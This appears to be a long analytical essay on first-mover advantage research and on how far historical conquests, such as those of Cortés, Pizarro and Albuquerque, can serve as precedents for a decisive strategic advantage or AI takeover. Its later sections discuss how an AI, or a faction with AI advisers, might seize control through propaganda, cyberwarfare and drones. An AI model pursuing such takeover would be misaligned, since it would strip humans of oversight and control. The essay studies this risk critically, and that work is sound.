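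Golder and Tellis came closer to this than PIMS did because they used sources from the time. But they studied only categories that had lasted, and they admitted that researchers may be able to settle a category's boundaries only in retrospect. Robinson and colleagues recommend combining historical records with the knowledge of people in the industry, because either can mislead when used alone. That is sensible as long as these experts help define the market without choosing the pioneer from among its winners.

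The rule will sometimes give an answer that later seems foolish, as it may for Xerox, and it leaves some judgement to the researcher. Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that he once abandoned a study of dotcom companies over questions such as whether a firm that entered two days after another was also a first mover, and how to classify the first firm to exploit a niche in a larger field. Lieberman and Montgomery doubted that historical research could remove this subjective element. But a researcher who makes these choices in advance at least cannot adjust them to suit the winners. The same precaution is useful when studying states, where "first" might mean the first to invent a weapon, to test it or to have enough of it to matter. A historian who calls a state the technological leader of its time because it conquered its neighbours cannot then use the conquest as evidence that technological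 leaders tend to win.

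## What counts as an advantage

After researchers have decided which firms were pioneers and found the ones that failed, they must choose a measure of success. Most have used market share. Lieberman and Montgomery argued in 2012 that profit is probably a more meaningful reward, and that share is popular because it is the easiest to measure. A third option is survival.

The three measures give different results. *A Systematic Assessment of First-mover Advantages* (Tsuchihashi and Hamada, 2014) reviewed 31 articles containing 261 statistical tests of whether entering a market early improves a firm's performance. Some tests compared the first entrant with all other firms. Others used finer distinctions, such as how long each firm waited to enter.

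| Measure of success | All tests: found an advantage | First entrant against all others: found an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | 77 of 91 (85%) | 15 of 15 |
| Profit | 27 of 41 (66%) | 5 of 10 |
| Survival | 7 of 17 (41%) | 5 of 8 |

Early entrants did significantly worse than later ones in 5 of the 17 survival tests, but in only 2 of the 91 market share tests.

These counts don't show how large any advantage was. Profits vary more than market shares, so a real advantage in profit is harder to detect. All 17 survival tests came from five articles. The review may itself have survivorship bias, because Tsuchihashi and Hamada searched for published articles, and studies that find no effect are often harder to publish.

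### Market share without profit

A pioneer has the whole market to itself until a second firm arrives. It can then lose customers every year and still have the largest share for a long time. If a researcher finds that early entrants have larger shares, part of the explanation may be that they started with the whole market.

A larger market share doesn't always bring higher prices or profits. Lieberman and Montgomery's 1998 retrospective cites a study by Tufano of 58 financial innovations, which found that pioneers won more of the business than their imitators but could not charge higher prices. Cui and Lui studied 4,480 firms in China and found that early foreign investors had a small advantage in market share and little or none in profit.

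Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, found that pioneering business units were less profitable than later entrants in the long run, in both consumer and industrial goods. The pioneers had the usual advantage with customers, but their higher costs more than cancelled it out. A pioneer can therefore have a larger market share than a follower and still make less profit. In a hypothetical market with sales of £100 million, a pioneer with a 40% share and a 5% profit margin makes £2 million, while a follower with a 25% share and a 12% margin makes £3 million.

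### How long an advantage has to last

Boulding and Christen also found that pioneers were more profitable than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years, depending on the sample and the measure of profit, and less profitable after that. So a researcher who studied ten-year-old businesses and another who studied twenty-year-old ones could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

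The second researcher would not have shown that going first was a bad decision, either. Suppose a pioneer earns £2 million a year more than it would have earned by following, for 13 years, and then £1 million a year less. In year 20 it earns less than it would have as a follower, but it is still £19 million ahead in total. It would not lose the whole gain until year 39, or later if it had invested the early profits.

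Boulding and Christen's 12 to 14 years should not be taken as a forecast for a new pioneer, because the pioneers in their PIMS data were self-described and had survived. Golder and Tellis also counted pioneers that failed, and found that pioneers led their markets for a median of only five years.

Results from very short periods can also mislead. Luo and Peng studied 96 wholly or partly foreign-owned businesses in China and found that early entrants earned higher returns on sales and equity. But in a separate test of the first three years of operation, early entrants' return on investment was a little over half that of late entrants. Market share changes more gradually, and Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban concluded in *Order of Market Entry* (1995) that pioneers' share advantages decline slowly in mature markets.

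How long a lead has to last depends on what its holder can do with it. A state, unlike a firm, might try to disarm its rivals before its lead ran out, so even a short lead could have permanent effects. Anyone who uses a historical lead as evidence about decisive strategic advantage should therefore report how long it lasted and whether the leader used it to stop others from catching up.

### Which methods find an advantage

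By the mid-1990s there were enough studies for researchers to examine the methods themselves. VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, collected 90 tests from 22 studies. They sorted the results into significant advantages, advantages too small to be statistically significant, and disadvantages. Then they checked whether the results depended on four practices that critics had questioned:

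- using market share as the measure of performance
- studying individually selected industries, which might be ones where first movers were known to do well
- failing to control for how strong the competing firms were
- leaving out firms that had not survived

Tests that used market share were much more likely to find an advantage. Selecting industries individually and failing to control for competitive strength also made a significant difference. But VanderWerf and Mahon found little evidence that leaving out firms that had not survived changed a test's result. Lieberman and Montgomery, who had warned about this bias, called the finding surprising.

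According to Lieberman and Montgomery's summary, the estimated chance of finding an advantage was 99% for a test that used all four practices and 8% for a test that used none. VanderWerf and Mahon concluded that random error alone could explain the advantages found by tests that used none of the practices.

This evidence contradicts the popular claim that survivorship bias explains away first-mover advantage. Tests that included failed firms did not find an advantage much less often than tests that excluded them. The choice of measure, the choice of industries and the strength of the firms all seem to have affected the results more.

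This doesn't contradict Golder and Tellis, who estimated how well pioneers do. VanderWerf and Mahon looked at whether studies found that pioneers do *better than followers*. Missing failures can distort that comparison much less, as in the earlier example with PIMS market shares.

Golder and Tellis's other complaint was that successful followers had been counted as pioneers. This was not one of the four practices. A study can include every firm that died after its records begin and still identify the wrong firm as the pioneer.

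There is also some reason to doubt VanderWerf and Mahon's finding of "little evidence" of survivor bias. Lieberman and Montgomery wrote in 1998 that nearly all first-mover studies had relied on retrospective accounts, which tend to omit firms that failed. If so, VanderWerf and Mahon had few tests without this fault to compare with the rest, and could have missed a real effect.

A researcher who picks an industry because its early entrants became famous is selecting on the outcome, even if she then counts every firm in it. The same problem would arise if a historian studied the Spanish conquests in the Americas and included every Spanish expedition there that failed, but never asked why she had chosen that region and century. Including the failures would improve the sample, but it would not remove the bias in choosing where and when to look.

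### Strong firms that choose to go first

Controlling for competitive strength matters because, as Lieberman noted in his encyclopedia entry, capable firms may be more likely to go first. Economists call this self-selection.

The American television industry may be an example. *Entry-timing strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) describes a study by Klepper and Simons, who found that firms with experience in radio survived longer than other entrants. The larger and more experienced firms also entered earlier and dominated the industry throughout its history. Someone who looked only at entry dates would mistake the benefit of radio experience for a benefit of entering early.

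Franco and colleagues found that, in the hard disk drive industry, entering a market first helped only technologically strong firms. Technologically weak pioneers were less likely to survive than other kinds of firms, including late entrants.

Self-selection doesn't always favour pioneers. In 1992 Robinson, Fornell and Sullivan compared the skills of 171 entrants, mostly large American companies moving into new lines of business. Firms with strong marketing skills tended to enter later, while research skills had no discernible effect on timing. Pioneers were different from later entrants but not stronger overall, contrary to what Lieberman and Montgomery had suspected. The sample contained few independent start-ups, so the result may not hold for them.

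Some of the share advantage also remains under better controls. Murthi, Srinivasan and Kalyanaram followed 236 business units for three years and found that pioneers still had larger market shares after allowing for differences in managerial skill, including those they couldn't observe directly.

According to UCLA Anderson Review, Kubilay Cirik and Richard Makadok argue in a 2023 *Academy of Management Review* article that comparing pioneers with followers cannot show whether going first helped or whether the pioneers were already stronger. They propose also comparing how the pioneer did with how the same firm would have done if it had not pioneered.

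The relation between the two comparisons is simple arithmetic. Let *P* be what the pioneer earned, *F* what the follower earned, and *P\** what the pioneer would have earned by following. Then:

*P* − *F* = (*P* − *P\**) + (*P\** − *F*)

The left side is the pioneer's lead over the follower. The first bracket is what the pioneer gained or lost by going first, and the second is the difference that would have existed anyway.

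Suppose a large company enters a market first and earns £50 million, while a weaker follower earns £30 million. If the large company would have earned £60 million by waiting, going first cost it £10 million, even though it earned £20 million more than its rival. Now suppose a start-up enters first and earns £10 million, and a much larger company enters later and earns £40 million. If the start-up would have earned only £2 million as a follower, going first was the right choice, even though it earned £30 million less than its rival.

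Nobody observes *P\**, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from similar firms that followed or from the same firm's record in other markets. Boulding and Christen found strong support for treating entry order as a choice that firms make.

The two comparisons are also useful for different questions about AI. A government deciding whether to race needs to know how much more it would gain by going first than by following. Someone forecasting only whether the leading project will dominate may not need to separate the effects of being first and being strong, as long as the historical leaders were strong in similar ways. Evidence that the strongest state usually wins could support a forecast of dominance without giving anyone a reason to race.

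### When going first helps

Lieberman and Montgomery think people should be suspicious of any claim about first-mover advantage that doesn't identify a plausible mechanism. They give the same four mechanisms as Lieberman's encyclopedia entry: proprietary technology, scarce assets, switching costs and network effects (the product becoming more useful as more people join). Each gives a pioneer an opportunity but doesn't guarantee success.

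Keeping technology proprietary is often hard. Edwin Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators could copy patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and that 60% of those he studied had been copied within four years. He later found that detailed information about new products and processes tended to leak within about a year. Other research suggests that in many industries a head start and production experience protect a firm better than patents. But even experience may not keep rivals out. Lieberman found that production technology spread widely enough for followers to enter late in 39 chemical industries, despite strong learning effects.

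Scarce assets can be raw materials, good locations or a place in customers' minds. Researchers in Trondheim, Norway, found that early discount grocers kept an advantage with shoppers even though the chains' stores were similar. Skilled staff are a less secure asset because they can leave for a competitor.

Switching costs include the time customers spend learning to use a product, the software they buy to go with it, and the incentives companies offer them to stay, such as frequent flyer programmes. These costs can protect a pioneer even from a somewhat better rival.

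The evidence is mixed on whether network effects favour whoever arrives first. In *First in, First out?*, Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy (2004) studied 45 office products and consumer durables and found that, on average, pioneers survived for less time where network effects were stronger. For radically new and technology-intensive products, however, pioneers survived longer where network effects were stronger. Larger pioneers also benefited more from network effects.

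Compatibility is part of the explanation. Black-and-white sets could not receive broadcasts from the colour television system CBS developed, and CBS's colour sets could not receive black-and-white programmes. Colour television took off only after RCA introduced a compatible system. Until then, the existing network of viewers and broadcasters had hindered the adoption of colour.

A pioneer can also keep its technology secret and still lose to a competitor with a better one. Fosfuri and colleagues report that several studies agree that when technology changes rapidly, early entrants can be tied to an older version while later entrants start with the new one. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2016 study of European mobile phone operators in which the pioneers of 2G networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived.

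Samsung is a counterexample. It became the market leader in DRAM, a type of computer memory, and then entered each new generation before its rivals. Prices were high while it had little competition, and it reinvested the profits in developing the next generation. Lieberman and Montgomery treat this as a case in which success and early entry each caused the other.

Arguments about AI takeoff often rely on a similar loop, in which a lead in AI produces resources or research that extend the lead. Samsung had such a loop in a fast-moving technology, but the 2G operators were pioneers and didn't get one. Averages across past industries won't settle which case a leading AI project would resemble, because that depends on how AI research works.

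### The shrinking head start

All four mechanisms take time to work, and pioneers in the later twentieth century had less time than their predecessors. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long 46 major product innovations were on sale before competitors began to enter. The average fell from almost 33 years around the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

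Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the pioneers' cost advantages. Growing markets also made entry more attractive. The timing of entry matters because pioneers tend to gain a larger market-share advantage the longer they are alone in the market, as Huff and Robinson found in 34 categories of consumer goods. But another study found that faster entry by followers did not completely remove the pioneer's advantage.

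The fall is so large that it is probably real, but the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The sample consists of major innovations, so it leaves out products that nobody copied because nobody wanted them. Also, an innovation from the 1970s could not have shown a 33-year gap by the time Agarwal and Gort published, so very slow imitation could appear only in the older part of their data.

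These figures show when rivals entered the market, which may be long before any of them caught up. A competitor with a poor product and 1% of the market would end the pioneer's time as the only seller without threatening its lead.

### What researchers now think

In 2005 Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that for each study proving first-mover advantages exist, another proves they don't. But when Tsuchihashi and Hamada later counted tests, 64% showed an advantage and about 10% showed a disadvantage. More than a third of those tests, however, used market share, the measure most favourable to pioneers.

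Szymanski, Troy and Bharadwaj (1995) combined earlier results in *Order of Entry and Business Performance*. They found that early entrants have larger market shares on average, but concluded that the effect depends on a firm's strategy and market. Most later researchers have followed them in asking when entering first helps, rather than whether it does.

*Conundra and Progress* (2013), Lieberman and Montgomery's last joint review of the field, refers to "several elephants in the room that nobody wants to talk about". UCLA Anderson Review lists the main ones as biased and inconsistent data, sample selection bias, disagreement about how long an advantage must last, and varying definitions of basic terms such as "market" and "first-mover". Lieberman and Montgomery had raised most of these problems in 1988. In the same journal issue as *Conundra and Progress*, Fosfuri and colleagues agreed that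 selection bias and definitions were still problems, but they were more hopeful that better methods would produce consistent results.

In 2026 Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that being first is better "in some circumstances" and that nobody can claim more than that. He thinks industry giants should probably be fast followers, ready to enter once a pioneer has paid to create the market. A small start-up has little choice but to pioneer a market or a niche within one, although most of the dotcom companies that tried this in the 1990s failed. He also suspects luck matters more than researchers like to admit, and he finds the outcome unsatisfying.

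## What counts as a precedent for decisive strategic advantage

A state that wins a war has shown only that it could win that war. To serve as a precedent for decisive strategic advantage, a past case has to pass four further tests:

- The winner had its lead before the contest began.
- It won because of that lead.
- It gained control over its rivals, and did not just win a battle or a province.
- It kept that control.

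To show that one side had a lead before the fighting began, a historian needs evidence from before then, such as what weapons each side had, and cannot rely on the victory itself.

It is harder to show that the lead caused the victory, because a state can come to dominate its neighbours without any special technology. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) describes how this can happen. When one state starts to look dangerous, distant states may leave the fighting to its neighbours, and some neighbours may join it for a share of the spoils. An ambitious ruler can encourage this by buying off opponents one at a time. An empire that grew this way might last for centuries and still be weak evidence about what a technological lead can do.

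Control also requires more than the ability to do damage. The EA Forum entry on decisive strategic advantage points out that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. A state that could ruin its rivals but couldn't stop them from hitting back would not control them.

How long control has to last depends on what the case is meant to support. Bostrom thinks the holder of a decisive strategic advantage might use it to create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external. That is a strict standard for historical rulers, since a conqueror whose own generals later overthrew him would fail it. A historian could choose a looser standard in advance, such as control for fifty years.

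### Regional and world domination

No empire has controlled the whole world. Even Rome, which Kaufman and colleagues call the archetype of a single empire dominating its state system, did not rule neighbours such as the Parthian Empire and the larger German tribes. Kaufman and colleagues therefore treat domination as a matter of degree and ask how much of a system one state controlled.

Domination has been common at the regional level. Many scholars of international relations expect states to band together against any power that threatens to dominate them, but they base this mainly on the history of modern Europe. Kaufman and colleagues collected eight studies of other state systems, including ancient China, India and the Middle East, and found that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". People who doubt that one power could dominate the rest may therefore be relying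 on a selected region, just as believers may be relying on selected conquests. Eight systems are too few to give a base rate, though, and the editors deliberately looked for cases outside modern Europe.

A regional empire still faces outside powers, whereas a state that ruled the world would not. An expanding empire keeps meeting new neighbours, and the historian Ludwig Dehio argued that outside powers, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored the balance in Europe. Regional cases therefore probably understate how hard it is to achieve world domination, though they may also overstate how hard it is to keep.

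### Having the power and using it

According to Grace's notes, Bostrom treats gaining a decisive strategic advantage and using it to create a singleton as two separate questions. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* combines them. It requires an actor to have both the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, while continuing to develop its own. It includes political will because a method an actor would never use, even in retaliation, is hardly an advantage. For example, a bioweapon that killed 99% of humanity might suit a terrorist group, but a democratic government would not consider it.

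This definition is sensible for planning defences, but it causes trouble when counting past cases, because the best evidence that a government had the will to do something is usually that it did it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years and did not use it to take over the world. Bostrom's definition still lets historians ask whether it could have, but the later definition would let them drop the case on the grounds that the will was missing. If researchers did this whenever a leader held back, their list would include only advantages that somebody had used.

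Recording power and will separately is better, especially since an AI's will might differ from a government's. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that stop humans from exploiting a decisive strategic advantage would not stop an artificial system. For instance, people are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might not be. If Bostrom is right, governments' past restraint is poor evidence of how an AI would behave, but what those governments could have done is still relevant.

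Using a lead doesn't have to involve violence. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that if a capability is public, the threat of using it may be enough to make rivals back down. A ruler whose neighbours gave in without a fight has used a lead successfully, but there may be no war to write about.

### From event to famous example

An event has to pass through several stages before a modern writer can cite it as a precedent, and cases drop out at every stage. Somebody has to gain a lead, try to use it, win and keep the gains. Then somebody has to record what happened, and later generations have to remember it.

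| Stage | Cases that drop out | Effect of leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains a lead | Sides that won without one | Leads look more important to victory than they were |
| The leader tries to use it | Leads that nobody used | Leaders seem to have dominated more often than they did |
| The leader wins | Failed attempts | Success rate too high |
| The leader keeps the gains | Conquests that soon collapsed | Rate of lasting success too high |
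| Somebody records it | Mostly failures, but also conquests of people who left no records | Success rate usually too high |
| People remember it | Undramatic cases of every kind | Too high if people remember victories, too low if they collect famous defeats |

The number of missing cases can grow quickly. Suppose 100 states gain a large lead over their rivals. Forty try to dominate them, ten succeed, and five of those ten keep their gains. Records survive of all five lasting conquests, three of the five that collapsed and nine of the 30 failed attempts. Modern writers cite four of the lasting conquests, one that collapsed and one failed attempt.

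Lasting domination occurs in four of the six famous cases (67%) and in five of the 17 cases in the surviving records (29%). The true rate is 12.5% among states that tried and 5% among all states with a lead.

The 5% figure counts the 60 states that never tried to dominate as failures. That is correct for measuring how often leaders end up dominating. For measuring how often a lead gives a state the *power* to dominate, some of the 60 may belong with the successes. That rate is 5% if none of them could have succeeded and 65% if all of them could have. Leaving out unused leads can therefore make a lead look more or less powerful than it was, depending on why the leaders held back.

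A writer can also choose cases by their supposed cause. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an invented population. Four out of five hand-picked successes share a feature, but only six of all 17 successes have it. Once the failures are included, the feature occurs with failure more often than with success. Similarly, a writer who believes technological leads are decisive can choose conquests in which the winners had better weapons and leave out those in which they had more soldiers or better allies.

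*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, introduces its cases of takeover by saying that history "often shows" the stronger party dictating the future. That may be true, but cases chosen to illustrate a risk can't show how common such outcomes were.

### How examples affect belief

*Believing in First Mover Advantage* describes a series of experiments Bolton ran while at the Wharton School to test whether people believe going first is an advantage because they have heard so many stories about winners. The results were more complicated than that explanation suggests.

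In one experiment, 85 students either listed four situations in which going first is an advantage, listed four in which it is a disadvantage, or listed nothing. They then read about two firms planning to launch the same new product about six months apart, and rated which would be more successful on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favoured the first firm. Students who listed advantages gave an average rating of 1.07, and those who listed nothing gave 1.09. Listing advantages did not raise the rating, because the students already favoured the first firm. Those who listed disadvantages gave an average of 0.64, but this drop could easily have been due to chance.

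In a second experiment, Bolton supplied the example herself. She gave 94 students a description of curling, in which teams slide stones towards a target. One version explained why playing the first stone is an advantage, another explained why playing second is, and a third said nothing about order. The average ratings for the firm that launched first were 1.41, 0.48 and 1.09 in those three groups. The counterexample seemed to weaken the students' belief, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they did not switch to favouring the second firm.

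Marketing professionals behaved similarly. Bolton recruited 85 members of the American Marketing Association and asked some of them for examples of first movers succeeding, failing or both. When they had to choose one firm to invest in, 53% of those who had thought only of failures chose the first mover, compared with 81% of everyone else. But a programming error lost some of the data, leaving only 17 people in the group that thought of failures. Their ratings of the two firms' prospects also did not differ significantly from the others'.

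These experiments were small, so they could have missed a modest effect of winning examples. They also don't show that the participants were wrong. The students mostly gave the first firm around 60% of a two-firm market. Urban's old rule for packaged goods, which came from surviving brands, would give it about 59%.

Lifchits and colleagues found a much larger effect on a question people had no settled opinion about. They asked 1,317 people to bet on whether a founder who graduated from college or one who dropped out was more likely to create a company worth over a billion dollars. One group first saw the names of five graduates who had co-founded such companies, including Facebook and Spotify. A second group saw the names of five dropouts who had co-founded the same companies, and a third saw no examples.

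Of the participants who saw examples of graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples. Everyone in the analysis who saw examples had correctly answered that the researchers had chosen those examples to fit one side. They also knew that the bet would be settled using different companies, and a correct bet paid a dollar.

A bet can exaggerate a small change of mind, since someone who is almost undecided has to choose a side. But most participants said they were at least fairly confident, and many made up reasons why graduates or dropouts do better.

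The two sets of results are consistent if examples matter most to people who don't already have a view. Neither study covered wars or AI, so applying the results to arguments about decisive strategic advantage is a guess. Still, two or three vivid conquests could probably sway a reader new to the subject, even after a warning that they were hand-picked. Someone who already thinks that leaders win may hardly need the conquests, and a few counterexamples probably won't change their mind.

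Asking for reasons may work better than asking for examples. In another of Bolton's experiments, students who listed examples of first movers doing well estimated the first firm's share of profits at 61%, and those who listed examples of first movers doing badly estimated it at 59%. When students listed reasons instead, the estimates were 60% and 55%, a somewhat larger difference, though again just short of statistical significance.

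### The argument from zero

Sceptics answer any list of conquests by arguing that nobody has ever taken over the world, so the chance that somebody will do it with AI must be small. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* makes a similar argument about disasters. People have developed many technologies, and none has caused a catastrophe as the essay defines the word, so a new technology alone can't justify a risk estimate far above the base rate.

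This argument at least has a denominator, but someone has to define it. A common way to turn a run of failures into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened *s* times in *n* opportunities, its estimated chance of happening at the next one is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no successes, this is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 8% after 10 opportunities and 1% after 100.

The rule assumes that every opportunity has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that once *p* is fixed, the result of one opportunity doesn't affect the next. It also assumes that before seeing any evidence, we should consider every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each failure makes high values of *p* less believable. Averaging *p* over the values that remain, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, gives:

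∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/[(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)] ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2)

Laplace's starting assumption implies a 50% chance of a world takeover when no opportunities are on record, which is far higher than most people would say. A different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1. After *n* failures, it gives a chance of 1/(2*n* + 2), which is 4.5% for 10 opportunities and 0.5% for 100, about half of Laplace's figures.

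How opportunities are counted matters more than which formula is used. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used the Jeffreys prior to estimate the chance that a threatening new technology would cause human extinction within ten years, given that no earlier one had. The estimate was 4.5% when he counted about ten broad categories of threatening invention, and 0.5% when he counted about 90 individual inventions. Both counts depended on his judgement of which inventions would have seemed threatening at the time. He thought such figures should perhaps be treated as upper bounds, because they ignore everything else we know about extinction.

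A run of failures is also compatible with a wide range of chances of success. If each opportunity had a 37% chance of success, ten failures in a row would still happen about 1% of the time. A run of 100 failures would be equally unlikely if the chance were 4.5%. Ten failures would therefore be surprising if takeover were easy, but we can't tell from them whether its chance is 1% or 10%.

Counting opportunities for world domination is even harder than counting threatening inventions. A Roman emperor had no means of ruling the Americas, so including him adds a failure that was certain. Each such case lowers the estimate but is no evidence of what would happen if somebody did have the means. Counting only the American nuclear monopoly, however, leaves *n* = 1, for which Laplace's rule gives 33%, and nearly all of that comes from the starting assumption.

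Counting periods of time doesn't remove the problem, because the estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Counting the eight decades since 1945 gives a 10% chance of a takeover in the next decade. If the count begins with the first states about 5,000 years ago, there have been some 500 decades without a takeover, and the estimate falls to 0.2%. The length of the periods hardly matters. Splitting the eight decades into 80 years gives a 1.2% chance for the next year and 11% for the next ten years together.

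The calculation's weakest assumption is that the chance is constant, because the dispute is about whether AI is different. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since states that have seen one bid for domination may arm themselves against the next. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that base rates are still useful when the present differs from the past, because they force people to say what is new. That is a good reason to start with the zero, but someone with specific evidence about AI should then move away from it as far as that evidence warrants.

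Both sides can also choose which outcome to count, and history has many cases of regional domination but none of world domination. Freitas-Groff discusses the complaint that such arguments end in "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing its preferred class of cases. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

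### Could anyone have seen a takeover?

Observer selection may be another reason to discount the lack of past world takeovers. It occurs when the conditions needed for someone to make an observation limit what they can observe. For example, nobody can find human extinction in the historical record, because nobody would be left to look. Freitas-Groff notes that observer selection may affect estimates of extinction risk. If it also applied to world takeover, the lack of past cases would tell us little about how likely a takeover is.

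Takeover is only partly comparable to extinction, because most takeovers would leave people alive. Those people would know who ruled them, and their historians could probably say how the takeover happened. People living under a permanent world government could ask whether anyone had ever taken over the world, and they would answer yes, though they wouldn't ask who might take over next. Because people could ask the first question whether or not a takeover had happened, the answer "no" is evidence that takeover is difficult.

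Some takeovers might kill everyone, which weakens the evidence from the absence of past takeovers. Suppose there have been ten opportunities for takeover, each with the same chance of success, either 37% or 1%. The probability of ten failures is about 1% if the chance was 37% and 90% if it was 1%, so finding no takeover favours the lower chance by about 90 to 1. Now suppose that half of all takeovers would have left no survivors. Among the histories in which somebody survives, about 2% show no takeover if the chance was 37%, and 95% if it was 1%. The evidence still favours the lower chance by about 48 to 1. This calculation weights each history by its probability rather than by how many people live in it, a choice that philosophers dispute.

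A hidden takeover would be a greater problem for the argument, because the survivors would wrongly report that no takeover had happened. A commenter on Grace's notes pointed out that a singleton might interfere very little with the rest of society. But it is hard to believe that a secret world government has let rival states build thousands of nuclear weapons.

Observer selection may matter more for smaller conquests. A society wiped out before it had writing could not leave its own account, and its conquerors may not have left one either. Some complete victories are therefore missing from history along with the failures, and there is no general way to tell how many.

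## The conquests of Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean ports

Kokotajlo wrote about Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque because he thought they had led small forces to victory over far larger powers in the early sixteenth century. He offered their conquests as counterexamples to the view that nobody could take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. On that view, only a major state could do it, or an AI whose power had grown much faster than the rest of the world's.

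Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon to conquer an empire of several million people. More than 200,000 lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. The emperor received him warily, and Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him. A Spanish governor then sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, because the expedition was illegal. Cortés defeated it and enlisted the survivors. In 1520 the city rebelled and the Spaniards fled with heavy losses, but returned the next year with a huge army of local allies and captured the city.

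Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor Atahualpa that he came in peace, captured him in an ambush at their meeting and gave orders through him for months. After killing Atahualpa, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals, took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through puppet rulers. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco.

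In 1506 Afonso helped the king of Portugal plan to seize strategic harbours around the Indian Ocean, rather than whole empires, and shut everyone else out of the ocean's trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon and gunpowder than he did.

### The four premises

From these cases Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it:

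- has only a tiny fraction of the world's resources
- has technology and diplomatic skill that are better than its enemies', but not much better
- knows very little about the place it is invading
- is quarrelling with itself

The last two premises are easy to accept. Spaniards had known about the American mainland for only about two decades when Cortés landed there. He had to fight other Spaniards, Pizarro later fought a civil war against other conquistadors, and Afonso took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival. The first premise is true of the Europeans themselves, but much less true of the armies they fought in.

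The second premise matters most for AI. Kokotajlo supports it by imagining that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. Kokotajlo doubts the warriors would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. So he thinks the Spaniards must also have had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests.

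There are two problems with the premise that the conquerors had only a modest technological lead. Some military historians think the gap in the Americas was enormous. Horses, steel weapons and disciplined formations were old in Europe and Asia but new to the Aztecs and Incas, and a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages. If these historians are right, only Afonso's campaign was won with a modest lead, but his ships were better than any others in the region.

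The evidence that the conquistadors were unusually cunning is also subject to survivorship bias. Kokotajlo's evidence is that they knew which promises they could break and which outrages local people would tolerate, but we know they judged this correctly mainly because they survived. A commander who took the same risks and died would probably be remembered as reckless.

Kokotajlo infers that better software for drones, cyberwarfare, intelligence and propaganda might be enough for an AI takeover, which would not require godlike technology such as swarms of self-replicating robots. He also suggests that the conflict might be between human factions rather than between humans and machines. A faction with AI advisers could defeat its rivals, and the advisers could end up as the real rulers.

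### The defence against cherry-picking

Kokotajlo expected readers to object that he had cherry-picked his cases. He replied that history has many great conquerors, but that three from the same small corner of Europe in the same few years could hardly be a coincidence. Dozens of less successful conquistadors followed them. He also denied that the conquistadors had "many failed attempts and a few successes". Cortés and Pizarro had beaten the two largest states in the Americas, and the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean where they could have failed.

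He also wrote that he began with only the cases of Cortés and Pizarro. He guessed that there would be a similar story from about the same time, went looking for one and found Afonso, whom he had never heard of before.

That is better than choosing all three cases for their results, but it is a weak test, because someone searching for another success will find one if any exist, however many expeditions failed. A stricter test would have been to take the next large expedition to the mainland after Cortés's, whatever its outcome. That might well have been Juan Ponce de León's 1521 voyage to Florida, where local warriors drove him off and fatally wounded him.

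The three cases are also not independent. Kokotajlo himself thinks Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, and both men benefited from the same diseases. Together, the cases are good evidence that something systematic was helping Europeans at the time, but weaker evidence about what it was.

### Counting the expeditions

Checking the claim about failed attempts requires a rule for which attempts to count. A simple rule is to include the well-documented armed expeditions that crossed the sea between 1509 and 1542 to conquer or settle a part of the American mainland that Castile did not yet hold. An expedition counts as a success if the settlement or government its leader set up lasted at least ten years.

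| Arrived | Leader and destination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1509 | Ojeda, Gulf of Urabá | Failed: settlers left within about a year |
| 1509 | Nicuesa, Veragua | Failed: most of the men died |
| 1519 | Cortés, Mexico | Succeeded |
| 1521 | Ponce de León, Florida | Failed: local warriors drove him off |
| 1524 | Pizarro, Pacific coast | Failed: turned back |
| 1524 | Hernández de Córdoba, Nicaragua | Succeeded |
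| 1525 | Bastidas, Santa Marta | Succeeded |
| 1526 | Ayllón, south-eastern North America | Failed: survivors left within months |
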